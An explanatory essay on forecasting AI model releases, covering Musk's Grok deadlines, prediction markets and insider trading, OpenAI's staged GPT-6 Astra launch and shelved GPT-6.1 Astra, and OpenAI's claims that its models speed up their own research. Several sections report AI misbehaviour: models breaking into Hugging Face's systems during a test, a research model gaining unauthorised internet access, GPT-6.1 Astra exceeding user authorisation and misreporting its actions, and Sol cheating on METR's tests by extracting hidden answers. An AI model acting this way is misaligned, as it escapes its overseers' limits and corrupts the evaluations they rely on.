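| 10 November 2026 | Grok 5 better than Opus 5.5 in "2 or 3 months" | 10 February 2027 | Unreleased | Not yet due |

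Musk also said on 28 June 2026 that xAI would release a new model "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of the year, according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). Counting only the numbered Grok models, xAI kept up this pace from July to September but missed October, since Grok 4.8 was still unreleased on 10 November. Outsiders would find it harder to check whether each model was trained from scratch. Grok 4.6 had the same 1.5 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as Grok 4.5, and Musk attributed its improvements to better fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which are later stages of training. xAI could have made those changes without training a new base model.

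### What makes an announcement informative

An announcement helps a forecaster if the speaker would have said something different had the release been further away. Four things affect whether that is the case.

A vague statement fits almost any outcome. Altman could have said "months" in February whether OpenAI was planning for May or November, but Musk's "12 September" would have made no sense if Grok 4.7 had needed another quarter. Musk's date was wrong by at least two days and was still more informative than "months", so a simple count of missed dates is unfair to people who give precise ones.

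An announcement made close to the release is usually more reliable, because less of the work can still go wrong. Altman said GPT-4.5 was "weeks" away 15 days before it launched, whereas Musk first promised Grok 5 almost five months before his deadline. A short lead time helps less when the remaining work is hard to predict. On 14 September, Musk said that Grok 4.8 would finish its main training that week and begin reinforcement learning. Eight weeks later it was still in reinforcement learning, and he called it "not yet incredible".

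The speaker's record shows whether he tends to announce the date he thinks most likely or a best-case date, which he could meet if nothing went wrong. A best-case date is still useful to readers who know that it is one. "If we're lucky" suggests that Musk's date for Grok 3 was a best case.

The last is what the company loses by missing the date. Economists call a statement "cheap talk" when the speaker can make it without penalty, and a post on X about a model due in five months is close to that. Musk missed two deadlines for Grok 5, and SpaceX still went public. A company takes a larger risk when it tells business customers that their old model will stop working on the day the new one arrives, because a delay would then break the customers' products. The audience also matters. Musk gave his November 2025 date to investors, along with a prediction that Grok 5 would be the smartest AI in the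 world by every measure.

### Correcting a date for past slips

A forecaster could add the speaker's average delay to each new date. This works badly for Musk, whose delays run from days to most of a year and tend to be longer for dates that were further away. A ratio handles this better:

$$r = \frac{\text{days from the statement to the release}}{\text{days from the statement to the stated date}}$$

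A ratio of 1 means the model came out on the stated date, and a ratio of 2 means the wait was twice as long as announced. Five of Musk's statements allow at least a rough calculation.

| Statement | Days to the stated date | Days to the release | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 in August | Up to 53 | Up to 34 | Below 1 |
| Grok 3 in 2024 | About 150 | About 200 | 1.3 |
| V9-Medium in three weeks | 21 | 44 | 2.1 |
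| Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026 | About 136 | At least 360 | At least 2.6 |
| Grok 5 before the end of 2025 | 146 | At least 460 | At least 3.1 |

The median ratio is 2.1 and will stay there however late Grok 5 is, because both Grok 5 ratios are already above it. The mean can't be calculated until Grok 5 comes out.

If Musk set the end-of-2026 target on 1 August, the deadline was 152 days away. Multiplying that by 2.1 gives 319 days, which moves the estimate to mid-June 2027.

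This estimate is rough. The two Grok 5 statements are about the same delayed model. Counting only the first leaves four ratios with a median of about 1.7, which moves the date to mid-April. The list omits Grok 4.7, whose ratio was probably low, because the day Musk first gave its date is unclear. Journalists also have more reason to write about missed deadlines than met ones, so the list may make his record look worse than it is.

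The same record gives a probability for the deadline itself. xAI met one of the six deadlines that have passed. Taking one in six (17%) at face value puts a lot of trust in six cases, so statisticians often add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, a correction known as Laplace's rule of succession:

$$P = \frac{1 + 1}{6 + 2} = 25\%$$

In the summer, that was a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that Grok 5 would be released by the end of 2026. By 10 November it was too high, because 51 days were left, Grok 4.8 had not come out, and Musk himself was talking about January or February.

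Altman gave no dates, so a forecaster can't correct his statements with a multiplier and can only note how long each phrase has turned out to mean so far. "Weeks" meant 15 days, "a couple of weeks" meant 12 days, "a few months" meant four months and "months" meant almost six. These are weak evidence at best, because there is only one example of each.

### How a launch market works

A prediction market sells contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract on "Grok 5 by 31 December" costs 20 cents, traders put the chance at roughly 20%. Polymarket and Kalshi use real money, Manifold uses play money, and Metaculus collects probabilities from forecasters without any trading. The Information reports that markets about AI products have become common on Polymarket and Kalshi.

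Markets often offer contracts on the same event with several deadlines, so their prices show when traders expect it. If a contract for release by 30 September costs 15 cents and one for release by 31 December costs 40 cents, traders see a 25% chance of a release between October and December and a 60% chance of a later release or none at all. A company's announcement should move these prices only as far as its record justifies. If traders had fully believed Musk in August 2025, a contract on the release of Grok 5 by the end of that year would have cost almost $1. Grok 5 was not released by then, so anyone who bought at that price and held the contract would have lost what they paid.

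The price also depends on the resolution criteria, which could easily cause disputes over Grok releases. On 28 June 2026 Musk announced that Grok 4.5 was in private testing at SpaceX and Tesla. SpaceX owned xAI by then, so its staff were insiders. Tesla is a separate company with the same chief executive, so a contract on release "by 30 June" could have paid out or expired worthless depending on whether its rules counted Tesla staff as outside users. For Grok 4.8, Musk planned a "soft rollout to Bot users" but did not make clear who would be eligible.

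A contract that refers to a model by name also depends on which model the company gives that name. OpenAI reportedly took the name GPT-5 away from Orion. xAI has kept the Grok 4 label through models of 1.5, 2.1 and 2.5 trillion parameters, while Grok 5 is reportedly 6 trillion. If the largest model kept being delayed, xAI could call a smaller one Grok 5, and a contract that mentions only the name would pay out.

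### Scoring a forecast

The usual way to grade a probability is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

$$B = (p - o)^2$$

Here p is the probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely wrong one scores 1, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Take two of Musk's dates and two forecasters. The first trusts Musk and gives every deadline 90%. The second gives every deadline 25%.

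| Deadline | Outcome | Score at 90% | Score at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 5 by 31 December 2025 | Missed | 0.81 | 0.06 |
| Grok 4.6 by 31 August 2026 | Met | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| Average | | 0.41 | 0.31 |

The sceptic scores modestly better overall but does badly on Grok 4.6. Both would have scored better if they had considered how far away each deadline was. The sceptic also has an unfair advantage, because the 25% comes from a record that includes these two outcomes. A fair test would use only what people knew when each statement was made.

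Scores also depend on when the forecast was made. If a market puts the chance of a release at 60% four months before the deadline and at 5% in the last week, and the model doesn't come out, the first price scores 0.36 and the second 0.0025. The second score is lower, and so better, because most of the time had run out, not because the traders had become better forecasters. A site that reports only its final prices will look very accurate on any question with a deadline.

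A proper test of launch markets would record prices at fixed times, such as 90, 30 and seven days before each deadline. It would include questions about models that never came out and compare the markets' scores with those of a simple base-rate forecast. Accurate election forecasts would be weak evidence that markets can predict launches, because a single company decides when to release a model and can change its mind the day before.

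### Insiders who trade on launches

Some people who know a launch date can bet on it. In February 2026, WIRED's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading* reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee after investigating activity on prediction markets. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, told staff that the employee had used confidential information "in connection with external prediction markets". OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades, so it is unknown whether any of the trades were about a launch.

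The evidence about launches comes from Polymarket's trading records, which are on a public blockchain. Anyone can follow an account's trades there without knowing who owns it. Unusual Whales, a financial data company, searched the records for OpenAI-related bets since March 2023 and flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspected insider trades, based on factors such as account age, trading history and bet size. Some were bets on the release dates of GPT-5, the video generator Sora and OpenAI's web browser. In the 40 hours before the browser launch, 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the correct outcome.

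This pattern is suspicious, but it doesn't prove the traders were insiders. WIRED did not report how many new accounts made large bets on launches that didn't happen. If such groups of accounts are common and most of them lose, 13 winners are weak evidence of insider trading. The missing figure also matters for using these bets to predict launches. Suppose a launch within the week looks 20% likely, which is odds of 1 to 4. If a burst of new accounts is four times as common before a real launch as at other times, the odds rise to even and the probability to 50%. If it is only one and a half times as common, the probability rises to 27%.

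In May 2026 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced charges against a Google software engineer who allegedly used confidential company data to bet on Polymarket (*Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). The case does not concern a model launch. According to the complaint, he risked about $2.75 million on Google-related markets between October and December 2025 and made about $1.2 million. No court had ruled on the allegations when prosecutors announced the charges.

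It is less clear how many people could have placed such bets. An FBI official said that the engineer had abused "elevated access", but Google told Axios that he had used a tool open to all employees (*Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case*, 2026). If Google is right, anyone on its staff could have seen the same material. Knowledge of a model launch can spread even further during the limited-access stage.

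Insider trading has mixed effects for someone reading prices. It can make a price more accurate, because a person who knows the release date moves the price towards the correct outcome by trading. Most of the improvement probably comes late, since companies often don't settle on a day until shortly before the launch. A price six months ahead more likely reflects the same public statements and past gaps that any outsider can study. A sharp rise two days before a deadline deserves more attention, especially if no news explains it.

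Insiders who know the planned release date can still be wrong about the actual one. Anyone at OpenAI who bet that GPT-6.1 Astra would be released in October, as planned, would have lost.

Forecasters also risk counting one leak twice. If an employee tells a friend the release date, the friend may post a rumour and buy contracts, which can raise the price. The rumour and the higher price would then come from the same leak, so neither independently confirms the other.

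Insider trading may make prices less useful over time, because ordinary traders lose money to people who already know the answer, and some will stop trading. Dismissals and prosecutions discourage insiders, which makes the market fairer but removes some of the information that made late prices accurate. Neither WIRED's article nor the prosecutors' announcement measures how accurate launch markets have been, so neither is a reason to prefer a market price to a base rate months before a release.

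## GPT-6 Astra: a staged release and a cancelled successor

OpenAI published three statements about GPT-6 Astra's risks in the four weeks before it released the model on 3 September 2026. None gave a release date, so an outsider had to work out what each one implied about timing. To compare them, suppose a forecaster was asked repeatedly that summer whether any outside customer would be able to use Astra by 30 September.

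### Four weeks of signals

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had Critical cyber capability. Critical is the level above High in the company's Preparedness Framework, an internal policy that sets the precautions each level of risk requires. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal.

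This confirmed that Astra existed and was far enough along for OpenAI to run its risk tests, which made an early release more plausible. But OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High for cyber risk, so there was no precedent for how long the safeguards for a Critical model would take.

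OpenAI itself cites the nearest precedent, a similar warning about biology that it gave in June 2025, at the High level. It released GPT-5 about two months later. One case at a lower level is weak evidence, but it suggests that a public warning can be part of preparing a release. Based on the gaps between past flagship releases, the chance of a release by 30 September was about 45%, and a careful forecaster had little reason to move far from that estimate.

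On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The pause followed an incident in July, when OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test. The two weeks were already over when OpenAI disclosed the pause, and Fortune (2026) noted that smaller-scale training and evaluations were continuing. However, a "significant number" of Astra workloads were still paused, as was OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run, and these pauses were more worrying for a September release than the two-week one.

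OpenAI did not say which model that run was for. If Astra needed the run, a release by the end of September was unlikely, perhaps 10%. If the run was for a later model, the hold hardly affected Astra, and the chance might have been 70%. A forecaster who could not tell which was true should have weighted the two cases equally, for a 40% chance of release by that date.

On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the large runs it had held back were for future versions of Astra, and that it had restarted the main one on 28 August. For the release date, OpenAI's judgement that the safeguards were good enough for release mattered more than its new rating of Astra as Critical, even though that rating sounds worse than "cannot rule out". OpenAI also planned to make the model available "soon" and described how access would work at launch. With 29 days left, a 90% chance of release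 in time would have been a reasonable forecast.

| Forecast made on | From past gaps alone | With the news so far |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | 45% | About 50% |
| 18 August | 37% | About 40% |
| 1 September | 26% | About 90% |

Someone who knows the outcome estimated the last column, so its first two figures could easily be 10 or 15 points off. The difference on 1 September is too large for an error of that size to matter. The forecast from past gaps was lowest two days before the release.

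### Stages by user and by capability

Two press reports on 3 September described the launch differently, and both were right. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI had released the model, while Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described a phased release, limited at first to businesses so that they could fix vulnerabilities. The forecaster's question, which asked about release to any outside customer, resolved yes that day, but a question about ChatGPT subscribers did not.

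Willison quoted OpenAI's promise to give them access "over the coming days", which was as vague as Altman's "months". A version of GPT-6 reached all ChatGPT users on 7 October, 34 days after the first organisations got Astra.

OpenAI staged the release by capability as well as by user group. At launch, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and others were to follow through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive use. The cyber results OpenAI published before launch came from the version with Daybreak Blue access, while the ordinary version was built to refuse much of that work. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

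A subscriber who selected Astra in September was therefore using a more restricted product than the one OpenAI had rated Critical. A model can be released long before its dangerous capabilities are widely available, so someone who wants to know when a capability becomes widely available needs to ask about the capability rather than the model's release.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the second pause

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* and Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* all rely on the Journal for the October date. Most outsiders therefore probably learned at the same time that the release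 had been planned and that it had been shelved, and had no chance to forecast either.

The model had failed on two points, according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. It sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised, for instance by carrying on without asking or by using outside tools when that was unsafe. It was also less reliable than GPT-6 Astra at telling users what it had done, but it was less likely to give up on a hard task. Jain described a trade-off, since training a model to persist when it meets obstacles can also teach it to ignore limits.

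OpenAI's own results for GPT-6 Astra gave little warning of this. On 1 September the company had called it "our most aligned model to date", meaning the one that best kept to its instructions and limits. In one set of tests that offered a forbidden shortcut, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to take it 56% of the time and Astra never did. A forecaster might have expected the next version to do at least as well.

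On 9 September OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Mint reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. Neither finding was about GPT-6.1 Astra, but both were reasons not to assume that good results would carry over to a new version.

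Outsiders can't check the tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI publishes a system card when it releases a model, so an unreleased model may never get one. The public evidence is mostly Jain's account, which is plausible because cancelling a flagship is expensive. But OpenAI also benefited, because Altman had joined other industry leaders that month in calling for slower development, and the cancellation made that call look sincere. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether weak demand or high running costs also played a part.

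The second training pause happened at almost the same time but was not the cause. On 20 September a research model in training gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have. Mint reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and disclosed the incident on 25 September. It said the model involved was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

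The pause may also have delayed testing of GPT-6.1 Astra, but the reasons Jain gave for shelving the model concern its behaviour. This matters for a forecast because a model waiting for a secure place to train can continue when the pause ends, while one that fails its tests needs more work of unknown length.

### October to December

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*. During those 22 days, an outsider relying on OpenAI's announcements would have believed that training was still paused and predicted too late a date for the next Astra. After the first pause, OpenAI had reported the main run's restart only four days after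 it happened.

Most of the evidence that the underlying problems were fixed also comes from OpenAI. The company used teams of AI agents to attack its own research systems, fixed the weaknesses they found and then restarted training. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems, reported further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

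GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, 50 days after news that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), OpenAI set the price per token (the unit of text developers pay for) 20% below GPT-6 Astra's. This time, OpenAI did not give selected organisations access first.

GPT-6.2 Astra may be a repaired GPT-6.1 Astra under a new number, or it may have come from a separate training run, and the launch dates don't show which. Digital Trends reported in September that OpenAI would keep refining the underlying model and might use the work in later versions of GPT-6. If GPT-6.2 Astra is the repaired model, customers got it between 17 and 47 days late, depending on which day in October OpenAI had planned to release it. If it came from a separate training run, OpenAI did cancel GPT-6.1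 Astra, and the successor may have arrived on time.

OpenAI's wording leaves open whether GPT-6.1 Astra was delayed or cancelled. *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes "holding back models like GPT‑6.1 Astra when we need more time", which sounds like a delay. But GPT-6.2 Astra was already on sale, so OpenAI had little reason to release the older version. A forecast question should therefore define cancellation in advance, for example as the company releasing a higher version in the same line first.

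OpenAI added in the same post that its safety requirements "slow the pace of model releases". The release dates show no sign of this, since the 75 days between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are close to the earlier average of 78. However, if GPT-6.1 Astra had come out on 15 October and GPT-6.2 Astra had kept its date, the gaps would have been 42 and 33 days, both shorter than any earlier gap between flagships. The interval looks regular partly because the release in the middle of it was cancelled, which makes it weaker evidence of a steady pace.

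### Gemini 3.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5

Like OpenAI, Google shelved a major model in 2026, Gemini 3.5 Pro, so a forecaster can't dismiss cancellation as a freak event at OpenAI. A contract that specified "Gemini 3.5 Pro" by name would probably expire worthless, however good Google's next model was.

Claude Fable 5 had the opposite problem. Anthropic launched the model, and a suspension then interrupted access for about 18 days. A question about its launch date would have resolved yes, and the suspension would not have changed that. But many people who ask about a launch want to know whether they will be able to use the model on a certain day, perhaps for a planned project. If an 18-day suspension falls within a model's first 60 days, a day picked at random from those 60 has a 30% chance of falling within the suspension, a risk that a list of launch dates doesn't show.

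### Why past gaps miss these events

A forecast based on past gaps between releases assumes that the same process will produce the next gap. Safety decisions break this assumption in two ways. The chance of a release stays close to zero while a model is failing its tests and rises sharply once it passes, as it did for GPT-6 Astra around 1 September. The tests can also change. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, and by November the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before it could reach customers. Every gap up to GPT-5.6 Sol predates that change.

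A single incident can delay several models at once. The July incident stopped some training for Astra and held back runs for its successors, although OpenAI said that Astra had played no part in it. This matters when forecasting more than one model. Suppose two models each have a 50% chance of release by a deadline. If their releases are independent, the chance that neither comes out by then is 25%. If there is a 20% chance of a pause that stops both, and each still has a 50% chance overall, the chance that neither comes out rises to 31%.

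Government action is even harder to estimate from a company's record, because the company doesn't make the decision. Semafor reported that the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Mythos, an Anthropic model with restricted access, on the day OpenAI launched Astra. No one could have predicted the ban from Anthropic's past release gaps. Such a ban affects one group of users and leaves the release date for everyone else unchanged.

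It is better to adjust a forecast only for events that are unusual compared with the record than to add a safety delay to every forecast. The 56 days before GPT-6 Astra already include a safety delay, since OpenAI admitted that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release. A forecaster who uses that gap and then adds two weeks for safety counts some of the delay twice.

When a pause has known dates, a forecaster can subtract its days from the waiting time. An 11-day pause in a 58-day period leaves 47 days for work, which lowers the constant-rate forecast from 52% to 45%. The correction should be smaller if the paused work was not needed for the next release. During the pause, the forecaster also has to guess how long it will last.

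### Cancellation as a separate outcome

The constant-rate formula has a further flaw when the question is about a named model. With enough time, its answer approaches 100%, as if every model came out eventually. Statisticians handle this by treating "never" as a possible outcome of its own. Let c be the chance that the company never releases the model, and F(t) the chance that it comes out within t days if it comes out at all. Then

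$$P(\text{released within } t \text{ days}) = (1 - c)\,F(t)$$

OpenAI's record gives a rough value for c. From GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, it released seven flagships and shelved one, or 12.5% of the eight. Laplace's correction for small samples raises this to 20%.

Both figures are unreliable because outsiders hear about only some cancelled models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had deactivated another unreleased model after the July incident. OpenAI never publicly named that model, and outsiders don't know whether it ever meant to sell it. However, GPT-6.1 Astra became widely known because OpenAI shelved it, so the record may overstate how common cancellation is among models that people were already expecting.

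The table applies a c of 20% to a hypothetical next Astra, using the constant rate from the first five gaps for F(t).

| Days since the last flagship | Released | Still to come | Never released | Chance of "never" if it is not out yet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 42% | 38% | 20% | 34% |
| 120 | 63% | 17% | 20% | 54% |
| 240 | 76% | 4% | 20% | 84% |

The last column shows that when cancellation is possible, a long wait is evidence that the model will never be released. Under the simple formula, which ignores cancellation, a model that has not appeared after 240 days is as likely to appear the next day as it was on the first day. The exact figures depend heavily on the starting value of 20%, and any news about the model should replace them. When OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards sufficient on 1 September, the chance of cancellation fell to a few per cent. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the report of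 28 September raised it to perhaps 90%.

That report should have had much less effect on forecasts of when OpenAI would release its next flagship, whatever its name. Three weeks after GPT-6 Astra, the gaps between past flagships suggested a 68% chance of another by the end of the year. It was reasonable to lower that somewhat, because OpenAI had just lost its most advanced candidate and paused training. But the company still had customers to keep, competitors to match and a nearly finished model to repair, so 55% or 60% would have been reasonable.

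## OpenAI's claims that its models help to build their successors

In 2026 OpenAI made three prominent claims about how its models contribute to its research. It said in February that GPT-5.3-Codex had helped to create itself, in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had trained a smaller model, and in September that OpenAI had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI had announced a deadline in advance only for the intern, so that is the only claim that outsiders could try to check as they would a release date.

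### GPT-5.3-Codex and "creating itself"

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) calls it "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself". OpenAI means that its staff used early versions of the model to work on later ones, since a model can't help with the training that produced it.

Researchers used the Codex coding tool to watch the training run, find faults and propose fixes. Codex also built applications that let them compare the new model's behaviour with its predecessors'. Engineers used it to find bugs in the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and files. In most of these examples, a person noticed a problem or had a question, then gave it to Codex.

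Some of the examples describe useful work that came too late to support the claim that the model helped to create itself. The model adjusted the number of chips in use as traffic rose during the launch. It also analysed data from alpha testing, when people were already trying it out.

OpenAI described the overall effect as "powerful acceleration" but gave no figure for it. The closest thing to a measurement came when a researcher wanted to know how much more work GPT-5.3-Codex did per turn. The model wrote simple text-matching rules to count clarifying questions and happy or unhappy replies, ran them over the session logs and reported that users were making more progress. The model was therefore assessing its own usefulness, and OpenAI published the conclusion without the numbers.

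Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) called headlines such as "Codex built itself" an overstatement, because some other software companies already used AI for similar work. Outsiders could test the finished model, but its scores don't show how much Codex contributed to building it. GPT-5.3-Codex beat GPT-5.2-Codex by 13 percentage points on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 and by 0.4 on another, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI might have achieved both results without AI's help, though it would have taken longer.

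### GPT-5.6 Sol and the training of Luna

The July claim was more specific. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) describes the new generation as "our strongest model yet for accelerating AI research". In a launch video, the company said its flagship, Sol, had post-trained Luna, the smallest model in the family. Post-training gives a model particular skills and behaviours after it has learned from a large amount of text.

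According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, a researcher gave Sol a "fairly under-specified prompt" to find the right training settings, pick suitable chips, launch the training script and check that everything was running correctly. Kathy Shi, an OpenAI researcher, said in the video that a team of senior researchers might previously have done this work, and that the automated researcher now felt "pretty close".

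Her colleague Jason Liu soon gave a more modest account. Liu said people had already used most of the settings for Sol's own post-training, and Sol had to adapt them to a smaller model and run the job. Liu still called this "a huge deal", since the work would otherwise have taken two staff researchers "maybe an extra two weeks".

That is about four person-weeks, based on one employee's guess about work that nobody did. OpenAI showed a partly redacted prompt, so outsiders could see roughly what the researcher asked for, but not how often Sol went wrong or how long people spent checking the result. The saving would have brought the release forward only if OpenAI was waiting for Luna. GPT-5.6 reached the public 77 days after GPT-5.5, longer than the 49-day gap before GPT-5.5, although many other things affect these gaps.

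OpenAI published firmer numbers three weeks later in *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026). Sol rewrote many of the company's kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on its chips. This and related work cut the cost of serving models by 20%. Sol also ran hundreds of experiments on its own draft model, a small model that predicts the next few tokens so that the large one only has to check them. The resulting changes made token generation over 15% more efficient. People had trained Sol to write kernels and built tools to verify its code.

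If serving costs fall by 20%, OpenAI can run 25% more AI work for the same money and use some of it to look for further improvements. But the saving doesn't make the agents more capable, and a second 25% gain would require a further 20% cut in costs. Outsiders can't verify the saving because they can see OpenAI's prices but not its costs.

### A self-improvement score

OpenAI also built a set of internal tests from real AI research tasks and combined the results into an "RSI Index" (for recursive self-improvement). Sol scored 16.2 points higher on the index than GPT-5.5.

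| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal research debugging | 68.3% | 67.8% | 50.8% | 50% |
| KernelGen | 61.1% | 49.2% | 22.4% | 29.3% |
| NanoGPT | 9.69% | 14.5% | 1.66% | 2.65% |
| PostTrainBench Lite | 50.3% | 51.5% | 29.6% | 38.8% |
| RSI Index | 57.9% | 56.3% | 41.9% | 41.7% |

The index supports OpenAI's claim that Sol is better than GPT-5.5 at this kind of work, since Sol beat GPT-5.5 on all four tests. It is less useful for judging how close Sol is to replacing researchers. Terra, which costs half as much, beat Sol on two of the four tests and came within two points overall. The plain average of Sol's four results is 47, which doesn't match its index score, so OpenAI must weight the tests or include others, and nobody can reconstruct the index from the published results.

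The same announcement said that the share of research computing power OpenAI spent on internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so this one must have started at 1% or less, and it could still be small. OpenAI warned that its usage figures "do not measure research progress on their own".

On the day of the launch, OpenAI also published its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which rates all three models below the Preparedness Framework's High level for AI self-improvement. This rating is compatible with the marketing, because a model can be the best research assistant so far without reaching that level.

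### What METR concluded about Sol

METR examined Sol before its general release. METR usually measures autonomy by time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, and usually more often on shorter ones.

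For Sol this method broke down because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) therefore calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
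| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. Its test suite also has few long tasks, with only five of 228 taking 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

METR nevertheless concluded on 26 June that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is evidence against the strongest form of self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor alone, but OpenAI had not claimed that. METR's conclusion does not establish how much Sol speeds up researchers who supervise it.

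The evaluation was only partly independent. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's raw reasoning and to a version without the usual safeguards, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. METR says this review did not change its conclusions. It also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information.

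### The research intern

OpenAI set the intern target on 28 October 2025, in a livestream with Altman and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The Information reported that Pachocki predicted AI that could do research "on the level of a research intern" by September 2026. Altman repeated the goal on X the next day, in a post that Kellogg (2025) reproduces in *Bluesky Thread*. He said the intern would run on "hundreds of thousands of GPUs" (the chips used for AI) and that OpenAI "may totally fail at this goal".

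A research intern is a vague standard, since some interns tidy data and others write papers. The target had become more precise by March 2026, when Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, described an "autonomous AI research intern" that could handle tasks that would take a person a few days.

On 6 September OpenAI announced that "according to our measurements" it had reached the goal. It defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The task length is the same as in March, but "under human direction" is easier to satisfy than "autonomous". The announcement also does not mention hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

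OpenAI set the target, wrote the definition, held the data and judged the result. Its staff had been optimistic for months. In July Noam Brown, a senior researcher, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks. His opinion is informed, but he gave it at a conference where OpenAI was recruiting.

The company's motives were mixed. Meeting a public target on time makes OpenAI look competent, and Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* notes that the news came a day after OpenAI admitted another case of model misbehavior. But at about the same time, Pachocki published an essay warning of the dangers of faster AI progress. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

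Most of the evidence in the announcement is about how much researchers use agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps). OpenAI also reported that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but noted that its computing power had grown too. One team stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems after attendance fell, which suggests that agents were answering many of their questions. High-level planning remained a "minimal fraction" of what agents wrote, so people were still deciding what to work on.

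### How often the agents succeeded

The most relevant evidence is a chart of how often agents completed the tasks that researchers gave them between January and July. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed and reported that success rates generally rose. But over the last six months, humans intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group.

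Those interventions are consistent with OpenAI's definition, which allows human direction, and human interns need help too. But they count against reading "intern" as someone who can complete an assignment unaided. The definition also includes tasks of a few days, while OpenAI quotes figures only for tasks that take a person one working day at most. The best public example of a longer task is the Luna job, which was two weeks' work for two people.

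Success rates can also rise without changing the time horizon at a stricter standard. Suppose agents complete 80% of half-hour tasks in both January and July, while their success on four-hour tasks rises from 20% to 40%. The 80% horizon would still be half an hour, despite the large improvement on longer tasks. Which figure matters more depends on the consequences of failure. A researcher who can spot a bad result in a minute gains from an agent that succeeds 40% of the time, but one who has to redo the analysis to find the mistake may not.

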